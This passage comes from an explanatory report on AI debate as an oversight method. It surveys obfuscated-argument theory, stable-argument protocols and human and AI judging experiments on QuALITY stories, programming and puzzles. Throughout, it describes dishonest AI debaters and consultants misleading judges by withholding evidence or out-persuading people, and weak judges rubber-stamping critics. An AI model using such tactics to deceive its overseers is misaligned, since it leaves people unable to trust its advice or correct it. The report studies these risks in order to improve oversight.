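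To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of turning out differently. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. In the 100-step argument, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to change, so ρ is 100. Now suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug are favourable, and two-thirds are. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is only 4.

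An honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument. If she has only unstable ones, she loses on average, even when both debaters know she is right. The method then rejects a true conclusion, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safer error. Their original definition of stability contained a mistake that led to an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error for the July 2026 version.

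Barnes admired the technical work but doubted that it should change many minds about how serious obfuscated arguments are. In an online discussion of the 2025 version, Barnes said that the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 report, where the difficulty was telling large honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a judge could already avoid false conclusions by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. One reply was that most people had not seen the problem this way, so the result should still change their minds. Barnes hoped either that the problem would prove rare in practice or that somebody would find rules for identifying when debaters have a quick way to tell good steps from bad. For example, mathematicians have such a way when they check the proof of a primality test, but nobody has one for the factors of RSA-2048.

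The protocol's designers largely accepted this. They had said from the start that they did not know whether most real questions have stable arguments. They could prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but somebody then has to know that the evidence is independent. Irving agreed with Barnes that experiments mattered, and hoped to build sets of questions that would expose obfuscated arguments.

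*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote with this protocol in mind, lists the absence of obfuscated arguments as a key assumption. The system it describes does research inside an AI company, in a setting where a few mistakes can do only limited damage. It does not handle questions that involve value judgments, and it gives no answer when a question has no stable argument. Those limits are reasonable for a research assistant, but they would exclude many of the questions a head of government most wants help with, and a leader in a crisis has to act even without an answer.

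### Results from 2026

Several papers published in 2026 arrive at the same condition, that the conclusion should not depend too heavily on any one step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule of the debate. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in individual subclaims, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

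Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it, 66 by her count, are correct and support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Checking five of the 66 at random would expose at least one of these about 79% of the time, compared with 5% for the 100-step argument with one false step. If Alice instead counts 50 supporting papers, a single bad one would remove her majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let him object instead.

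Their guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average. Their protocol can still require many debates when arguments have several levels. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false subclaim at each of five levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom in about one debate out of 1,000, and would need around 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice. Checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each of five levels would mean checking more than nine billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses people's judgments but not information about how they make them.

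Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a single AI system, which makes its case while the judge checks parts of it. They doubt that one of two debating systems can be relied on to tell the truth. One of their methods needs a conclusion that stays the same when a small share of the answers behind it are wrong. In the simplest case, if the conclusion can be wrong only when more than 5% of the answers are wrong, a wrong conclusion would get past 60 random checks less than 5% of the time. Earlier researchers had proved that no such method can work for every computation, since some results depend on all of the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgments more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view, which would help with careless errors but not with a mistake that everybody makes.

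A judge may need to spend very little time on a debate if the debaters are good enough. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. In one example, a debater, Alice, writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and her opponent, Bob, gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads the location and checks that result against the two that Alice used to get it. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit to the location. For a question that depends on a million bits of information, reading around 20 bits is enough.

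The judge uses most of those 20 queries only to find where to look, and the check itself is tiny. But the calculation assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the error, and an obfuscated argument prevents a debater from finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. The 20 queries therefore cover only the work of judging a debate after somebody has found the error.

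Occasional wrong verdicts may also harm training more than one would expect. In many kinds of machine learning, a good learner's error rate falls towards the share of wrong labels in its training data. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a system that learns from debates might never reach an error rate that low. For any fixed number, there are problems where each wrong verdict can lead to at least roughly that many mistakes. The theorem is about specially constructed problems, but it still weakens the hope that training will average out a judge's wrong verdicts, including those due to obfuscated arguments.

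### When the honest debater runs out of time

An honest debater can also lose a long debate without any obfuscation. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the world as a long list of facts. The debaters know all of them and take turns revealing one at a time. They can't lie, but they can choose which facts to reveal. The judge updates correctly on each fact, except for ignoring that a debater chose it. The judge stops after a fixed number of facts.

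Some questions are much harder for one side of a debate to argue. Suppose a dam is safe only if all ten of its gates work. An engineer who knows it is safe has to show the judge all ten, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If each gate independently had a 50% chance of working, a judge who has seen five working gates should still give the dam only a 1-in-32 chance of being safe.

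A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that seems to refute the honest debater's case but has an innocent explanation. The honest debater then has to use a turn explaining it, or several if the explanation is complicated. After enough such facts, the judge runs out of patience. On other questions, the answer stays in doubt until the end because the last fact revealed can always reverse it.

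In these cases the honest debater knows what to say and only needs time to say it. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debate reaches the truth if it has at least as many rounds as there are relevant facts. More time helps much less against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater doesn't know what to spend it on. Obfuscation would work even on a judge who reasons perfectly, unlike tricks that exploit a judge's psychology.

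Kovařík and Carey give the choice between two immigration policies as an example of a question on which a compelling lie might win. They also suggest a simple test: changing the order in which the debaters speak. If the outcome depends heavily on who goes last, the debate is probably far from the truth. A leader could try this by having two staff members hear the same advisers in opposite orders. The test would probably not reveal an obfuscated argument, because an honest debater who can't find the mistake has nothing more to say whether they speak first or last.

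### A forecast built from many estimates

Policy analysis often depends on long causal arguments. Suppose a finance minister wants to know whether a new tariff will bring in more money than it costs. A forecast might combine 50 estimates, such as how much of the tariff importers will pass on to customers, how many customers will switch to other goods, and whether other countries will retaliate. One adviser uses the forecast to argue that the tariff will pay for itself, and another says it won't.

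The minister can't check 50 estimates, and an honest forecast would be about as long and look about as reasonable, so the argument meets at least two of Barnes and Christiano's conditions. Whether a few bad steps could make it invalid depends on how the estimates combine. One or two errors may not matter if the forecast mostly averages the estimates, but small errors can build up if it multiplies them. Multiplying fifty estimates that are each 2% too high would give almost 2.7 times the correct result, though no single 2% error would look suspicious. If the errors went in random directions, the result would typically be off by only about 14%.

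The forecast may not meet the first condition, that both debaters know the conclusion is false. Often neither adviser knows whether the tariff will pay for itself. That is ordinary uncertainty, and both should tell the minister so. The condition is more likely to hold if the advisers have a separate reason to distrust the forecast. For example, they may know that the ministry's last ten tariff forecasts were all far too high, without knowing which estimates are wrong this time. The honest adviser would then do better to cite that record than to search for the mistake, because the minister can check ten past forecasts much more easily than a model with 50 estimates.

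Li and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an AI system carries out a social science research project. Such a project involves many decisions that could reasonably go more than one way. The system might calculate results for hundreds of groups of people and report only the most surprising one, and a reader who checked that calculation would find nothing wrong with it.

A minister could use their sensitivity rule without holding a debate, by asking how many of the 50 estimates would have to be wrong before the advice changed. If the advice depends on one particular estimate, the advisers can argue about that one. If an error in any of the 50 could change the advice, checking a few of them would give the minister little assurance. Several forecasts based on separate evidence would be more useful than a longer defence of this one.

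## Hidden stories argued by human debaters

Researchers at New York University reported a count of verdicts, which Barnes and Christiano did not. The NYU researchers used a large set of questions with an answer key, and compared judges who heard two sides with judges who heard one side or none.

### Why short stories

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions that test how well AI models understand long texts. Three-quarters of the questions are about stories, mostly science fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. Freelance writers read each text in full, up to 6,000 words, and then wrote questions about it. One group of online workers tried to answer each question in 45 seconds, long enough to skim the text or search for a phrase. Another group read at their own pace and also said whether the question had a single best answer.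 Pang and colleagues threw out the questions that most of these unhurried readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. They classed a question as hard if most of the hurried group got it wrong, which was true of about half the questions. When new readers answered a sample without hurrying, their majority vote matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones.

One question is about the main concern of an alien ship carrying a group of humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to the ship's masters, and a tempting wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The story has no bounty hunters, but someone who hasn't read it can't know that.

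Stories like this suit debate experiments because all the evidence is in one text. Anybody can become an expert on a story by reading for half an hour, and the same person still knows nothing about the next one. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael calls them a proxy, used because it is difficult to build repeatable tests around real expertise. The answer key records what careful readers agree a text means, so it is less certain than a count of prime numbers but much more certain than anything available for most policy questions.

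### Written arguments that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times as large for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

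The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds for each question and could search the whole story. Depending on the question, they had the story alone, the story and the extracts, or the story, the extracts and both arguments. For the largest group of questions, about half the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so the extracts helped but adding the arguments did not.

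Lack of time does not seem to explain this. Most judges finished early, and in a pilot, giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the main problem was that the two writers had worked separately, so neither had pointed out what was wrong with the other's case.

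Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They had freelance writers produce a rebuttal to each of the earlier arguments. They also picked the better half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges who saw the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

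The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges now abstained on about a fifth of the questions and got about 13% of the questions wrong, with or without the arguments. Several had said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they did not like to look indecisive. Heads of government probably often feel the same way.

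Poor writing was not the problem either. When Parrish and colleagues reread a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, they rated them above seven out of ten on average and found that most rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to answer. But they noticed two kinds of question. On some, one answer was plainly false, and the writer defending it had to lie or take facts out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both sides could make a reasonable case. They suspected that the questions of interpretation made debate especially difficult. A dispute over whether a sanctions policy has "worked" looks more like these questions than like the one about bounty hunters.

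### Taking the story away from the judge

In the 2023 study, Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The debaters and judges all came from this group, but nobody judged two questions about the same story. The researchers kept only hard questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context and that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

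The judge first gives a probability for each answer. The debaters then write opening statements at the same time, and take turns after that. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlights any passage copied from the story, so the judge knows the quotation is real but can't see the text around it. After each round the judge can ask questions, and gives new probabilities that the debaters can see. The judge decides when to end the debate. The software holds back each statement until both are ready, because dishonest debaters often take longer and the delay could give them away.

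In the 2018 proposal, a debater caught in a lie was supposed to lose automatically. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, believing it would help. Judges only had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct.

### An arms sale, judged twice

Michael and colleagues print several transcripts for one question, chosen because debate led the judge to the right answer and consultancy did not. The question is about *The Cool War*, a spy farce in which a Soviet agent called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans. The judge has to decide whether Pashkov wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans or wants to use them as scapegoats.

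The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the first round, the judge gave only a 30% probability to the correct answer, that the Cubans were scapegoats. The honest debater then pointed to later events in the story. Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans' room and drops it in a stolen car, and the police arrest the Cubans, who complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. The judge raised the probability to 60%, and to 99% after a third round.

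A different judge heard only a consultant arguing that Pashkov wanted trouble for the Americans. The consultant kept repeating the line about disturbances. The judge sensed that something was missing and asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrests but not the framing, and promised a proper quotation next time, but the judge didn't follow up. The consultant had mentioned the invoice going into Pashkov's pocket, but never said where it ended up. After 11 rounds the judge put 60% on the wrong answer, remarking that evidence might be hidden.

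Under the study's scoring rule, the first judge got −0.01 for putting 99% on the right answer and lost another 0.10 for two extra rounds, a total of −0.11. The second got −1.32 for putting 40% on the right answer and lost another 0.50 for ten extra rounds, a total of −1.82. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1.

Almost everything the consultant said was true, and the judge asked sensible questions. An adviser can mislead a minister in the same way, by quoting real documents and leaving one out. Unlike a minister who has not seen the file, a rival adviser who has read it knows which document to ask for.

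### What the judges got right

Over the whole study, judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies. Judges asked for more rounds in consultancy and saw more of the story (5.8%, compared with 3.5% in debate), but were still less accurate.

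Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Since judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, they must have believed honest consultants nearly 90% of the time. Judges could tell honest and dishonest consultants apart, but not well enough to be safe. A dishonest consultant could not do better by refusing to answer questions, since the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending and would conclude that it is wrong.

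Consultancy looks even worse when measured by score. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancy they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start. Most of the shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds, but even without it they would have done no better than by always saying 50%. They scored this badly despite being right 74% of the time because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge with that accuracy averages −1.18 by always claiming to be 95% sure, compared with −0.83 by always saying 74%.

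Judges were better calibrated in debate. The average gap between their final confidence and how often they were right was 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in consultancy. But their highest confidence ratings were too high under every arrangement. When judges of human debates said they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. This may be the most worrying result in the study for a leader, since people stop asking questions and act when they are nearly certain.

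### Why they went wrong

Michael and colleagues identified the causes of the wrong verdicts, often finding more than one for each. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so nobody could reply to the judge's new reasoning. They suggest requiring one more round in both situations. A leader could adopt the same rule and, after changing their mind in a meeting, wait until a later one to decide.

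In consultancy, the most common cause of wrong verdicts, accounting for 52% of them, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues argue that the mistakes in debate should become rarer as debaters and judges improve, while this failure should become more common as consultants get better at hiding things. Their argument is reasonable, but better debaters will also be better at defending wrong answers. The researchers admit that they could not easily tell how often a judge was right only because the dishonest debater had missed a stronger argument.

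The participants met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and the judges found ways to deal with a lone consultant. One was to describe how the story would go if the other answer were right and make the consultant find evidence against it. Another was to ask for the text around a quotation, or for passages picked at random, so that the consultant did not control everything the judge saw. Consultants learned to seem cooperative and to say that the story contained no evidence for the other side.

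### Why the result changed

Michael and colleagues give three reasons why they might have found a gain where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debaters always had to expect another round, in which an opponent could rebut a lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not read the story, so they had to rely on what the debaters told them.

Later work makes questions from the judge a less likely explanation. Khan and colleagues found that human judges of AI debates were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Similarly, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges did as well after one turn of debate as after two. Both results come from debates between AI models, so they are only indirect evidence about the NYU students. A debater who might face another round may also behave differently,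 even if that round never happens.

Verified quotations cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges in 2022 had them too. They could click on an extract and see it highlighted in the story. They also got feedback on their judging, but did not have the regular group discussions.

The hidden story remains the most plausible explanation for the difference, and Carro and colleagues also stress it when they contrast the two sets of results. Someone who can search the text has less need of a debater, and may be right to ignore one who might be lying. But no experiment has changed only whether judges can read the story. The debaters also changed, from freelance writers to competitive debaters, and so did the comparison. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best extracts. Michael and colleagues asked whether a second expert helps someone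 who would otherwise hear from only one, who may be lying. Even with the same judges and stories, the answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second.

The 2023 study also lacked an informative condition from 2022, in which judges saw the extracts without the arguments. In a debate, two people with opposite aims choose what the judge reads, and that selection might explain much of the gain even if the judge ignored the arguments. If so, a leader could get some of the benefit with little effort by asking two opposed advisers to mark the most important passages in a report, and reading those before hearing from either adviser.

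### How firm the ten points are

The gain is based on few mistakes, 24 in the debates and 25 in the consultancies. If judges had got one more debate wrong, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The margin of error on the ten-point gain is about ten points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to around 20. The study also had four conditions, including those with AI debaters, which allow six pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.008. That correction is probably too harsh, since human debate and human consultancy were the study's main concern.

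The verdicts were not independent either. The same 19 people appear throughout, and there were often several debates about one story. Judges differed considerably in skill. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, so the average depends on which judges were given which debates. Michael and colleagues reran the comparison with a model that allows for differences between judges, and the p-value rose slightly to 0.0487.

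That model does not account for timing. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers did not introduce consultancy until June. By then the participants had months of practice judging debates but were new to consultancy, which would tend to exaggerate the gain. They were also more experienced judges in general, which would tend to shrink it. These data cannot show which effect was larger.

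The 84% accuracy is also below the 90% that Barnes and Christiano's team had aimed for. Some of the shortfall is due to the questions. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the answer in the key was correct, and from these ratings Michael and colleagues estimated that even a judge with full knowledge of the story would score about 92.5%.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but short stories give little opportunity for them. A debater usually needs only a few claims, and an honest opponent who has read the story can look for the passage that contradicts a false one. The researchers point out that some expert knowledge cannot be quoted. A diplomat who has dealt with a foreign government for 20 years may be right that it is bluffing but have no document to prove it. Michael and colleagues also leave open whether debate would work on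 political and ethical questions.

### GPT-4 as a debater

In 87 of the study's debates and 76 of its consultancies, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. It also debated poorly, and in the debate about Pashkov, two copies of GPT-4 kept quoting the same sentence about disturbances. Across all the AI debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the human debates.

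This was true of GPT-4 in 2023, but newer models have overtaken it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to persuade quiz takers to choose right or wrong answers, and gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a person did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems moved people's opinions on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. Their advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce, since an AI system made to write at human speed and length did no better than debaters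 who had received extra coaching. A limit of 750 characters may therefore protect a judge more today than it did in 2023.

In both of these studies a single persuader talked to one person, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. Michael and colleagues had predicted that judge accuracy in debate and consultancy would diverge as the experts became more skilled. When human experts argued instead of GPT-4, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though neither change was statistically significant. If this pattern holds for AI systems that argue better than people, a leader who relies on one such system is more likely to be misled than the judges of 2023 were, and has more to gain from hearing a second system argue the other side.

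## Hidden stories argued by AI debaters, and tests without a hidden text

When GPT-4 argued in the New York University study, judges were no more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues tested the comparison again a few months later with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and used the most convincing of its 16 attempts at each argument. Their human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. That ten-point gain is as large as the one Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters.

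### Two copies of one model

The questions again came from QuALITY, and only the debaters could read the story. Each debate had three rounds, with arguments of up to 150 words. Consultants again had double the word limit. Software again checked quotations against the story, and the judges were told to trust only those it had verified.

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their answers best. They didn't select judges by accuracy, though that would have been simpler, because it requires an answer key, which nobody would have in real use. The judges got no feedback after their initial training. In the main test, they made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

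| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Reading the story | 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from the unhurried readers who tested the questions for Pang and colleagues. Khan and colleagues expected people to beat that figure here, because they had kept only questions that all of those readers got right. The 60% is also a rough comparison, since the people who answered without arguments had 24 different questions. The ten-point gain over consultancy is more reliable, but several judges answered each question, so one badly argued debate could mislead several of them. The 953 judgments are therefore weaker evidence than judgments on 953 separate questions.

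Judges also reported their confidence. After debates they were right more often than they expected, whereas judges in the New York University study were overconfident when they reported the highest confidence. After reading finished debates, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Combining up to six judges' verdicts on a question, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. A leader could copy this by asking six staff members to read the same debate separately and write down their answers and confidence levels before discussing it.

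### Measuring and increasing persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues call a debater persuasive if judges often choose its answer, right or wrong. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A debater rated 400 points above another should win ten times for every loss. GPT-4-Turbo, using the best of 16 attempts, had a rating of 141. Anthropic's Claude 2.1, using the best of four, had a rating of 79, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 59% of debates between them. These calculations don't need an answer key, so a developer could also measure and increase persuasiveness on questions that nobody can answer.

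The debaters became more persuasive without being retrained. A debater wrote several versions of its argument, and another AI model, which like the judge had not read the story, rated each version beside a stock reply in which the opponent merely claimed to be right. The debater then used the version with the highest rating. Another method, in which a model criticized a draft and the debater rewrote it, worked less well.

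In a tournament between 20 debaters, an AI judge found the models more persuasive when they defended right answers, especially the models that were more persuasive overall. When copies of the same model debated each other, AI judges were more accurate if the model was rated more persuasive. But with consultants, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so choosing the best of many attempts improves the arguments for wrong answers more. In a debate, the opponent also improves and can rebut those arguments.

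The evidence for human judges is more limited, because they heard only three of these debaters in comparable tests. They were less accurate when Claude 2.1 or the older GPT-3.5 argued than when GPT-4-Turbo did. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, although Claude's rating was 139 points higher than GPT-3.5's. Those ratings came from AI judges, and people apparently find different things persuasive.

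Later work found a weaker relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy, even with AI judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had a debater use the best of four attempts, which raised its rating but did not measurably change judge accuracy. Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had trained debaters in 2023 instead of selecting their arguments. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote a statement without seeing the other's, and the copy whose statement the judge preferred earned a reward that grew with the strength of the preference. Training made the debaters more persuasive, but AI judges were not clearly more accurate after hearing stronger debaters.

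Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the answer key for 1,586 questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge with the same training that saw no arguments stayed near 67%. Every version of the judge heard the same range of debaters, so the improvement came from practice at judging. Leaders rarely get this practice, because they may wait years to learn whether a decision was right and often never find out.

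In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers at New York University also trained a model by having it argue against itself, and AI judges became more accurate. Recchia and colleagues note that the toughest comparison in that work was double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for different answers, each as if there were no opponent, and the judge reads both arguments. In the group's preliminary tests, with one speech from each side, judges did about as well with double consultancy as with debate. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from reading a case for each answer, even if neither side replies to the other.

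### Quotations without the arguments

A judge who hasn't read the story learns from a debate both what parts of the story say and how the debaters interpret them. Khan and colleagues separated these in a test with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. In one version the debaters could only quote the story, in another they could only argue, and in a third they could do both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguments lowered accuracy because any use of the debaters' own words helped the side with the wrong answer.

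The New York University study had no such comparison. Parrish and colleagues had found that people also did slightly better with extracts alone than with extracts and arguments, though those people could search the story. Of the 16 human judges in the 2024 study who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When judges got a debate wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases and had failed to answer the opponent properly in 26%.

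So a large part of the gain probably came from debaters showing the judge pieces of the text. Opposed aims still matter for this, because in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. But the gain is in finding evidence, and a judge who sees a quotation in which the police find a planted invoice needs no special skill to understand it.

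Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on verified quotations. Without verification, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the real one could not tell. A leader who hears two advisers disagree about a classified file would similarly need a neutral person to confirm that each quotation is in the file.

The researchers also tested debate without a hidden text. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten public sets of test questions. It did better than it did alone on only one set, which covered common misconceptions. Judging debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help Claude 2, a less capable model, either. On very difficult science questions, the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case.

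### Mathematics and logic with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues studied this problem on a larger scale in 2024. All their judges were AI models standing in for people, so the experiment shows what weaker models can do with a stronger model's arguments. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were another copy of it and three weaker models. The researchers sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets had a hidden text. Five had nothing hidden and covered mathematics, logic, difficult science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth included images that everyone could see.

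Debate beat coin-toss consultancy across all nine sets. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate when it answered alone.
- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, by a margin that would arise by chance about 4% of the time.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no difference that the researchers could distinguish from chance.
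- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone.

Kenton and colleagues regard the two middle judges as the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro knew as much as the debaters. Debate helped the middle judges, the ones that were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them, a little or not at all.

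When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma. But all four, even the weakest, did best when they could read the text themselves. A leader with a ten-page report and two advisers who disagree about it should probably read the report first.

These tests may make debate look worse than it is, because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments. They may also make it look better, because the debaters had been trained with rewards for honesty, and such models can defend a wrong answer weakly. Khan and colleagues saw models concede outright, which leads the judge to the right answer without showing that debate works. The researchers preferred stories partly because a long text usually contains something to quote for either answer.

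Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to argue against it. Judges noticed a wrong choice far more often in these debates than with a lone adviser, but the opponent sometimes talked them out of a correct one. On the questions with a hidden text, where the model usually chose correctly, judges were more accurate overall with the lone adviser.

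Whether an opponent is worth having depends on how reliable the adviser is. Suppose a leader would otherwise follow the adviser every time, and an opponent gets the leader to reject half of the bad recommendations but also a tenth of the good ones. If following a bad recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the opponent helps only when the adviser is right less than about 83% of the time. If it does five times as much harm, that threshold rises to about 96%. An opponent therefore makes most sense for decisions such as going to war, where a mistake could be disastrous and doing nothing for now is tolerable.

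### A critic who checks better than the judge

More recent tests without a hidden text found larger gains from debate, but they used different rules. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer explained its own solution and there was no critic. This was a fairer comparison than coin-toss consultancy because the proposer always defended an answer it had chosen.

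Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and gave plain accuracy figures in the discussion below the post. On the logic puzzles, a critic raised judge accuracy by about 11 percentage points for both pairs of models, Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. One pair of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 7.6 points on programming and 2.5 on mathematics, and a pair of OpenAI's open models gained 5.0 on mathematics. The other three combinations of models and subjects showed no measurable gain.

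One of the five gains, from OpenAI's pair on mathematics, disappears under a harder comparison, while the other four remain. The judge did as well when shown only the solution, with no explanation and no critic. The proposer's explanation had made the judge too willing to agree, and the critic only corrected for that.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what it says. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing in the original experiments. Without a critic, OpenAI's smaller model did some checking of its own in at least 67% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarized what the two sides had said. The critic helped mainly by exposing wrong solutions. In the pairs that gained, judges accepted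 wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

Almost all of this came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole exchange. Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds were no better than one. All of these judges were AIs, and people may make better use of later rounds. In the debate about Pashkov and the Cubans, the human judge moved to the right answer only after the first round.

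There is reason to doubt that the judges were weighing the arguments. The review of how often they checked covered only verdicts that turned out to be correct, so it can't show what they did when the critic misled them. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of the cases it should have identified that it did identify) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic. Deferring to the critic works well while it is the better checker, but fails if somebody tampers with it or if it has an incentive to mislead.

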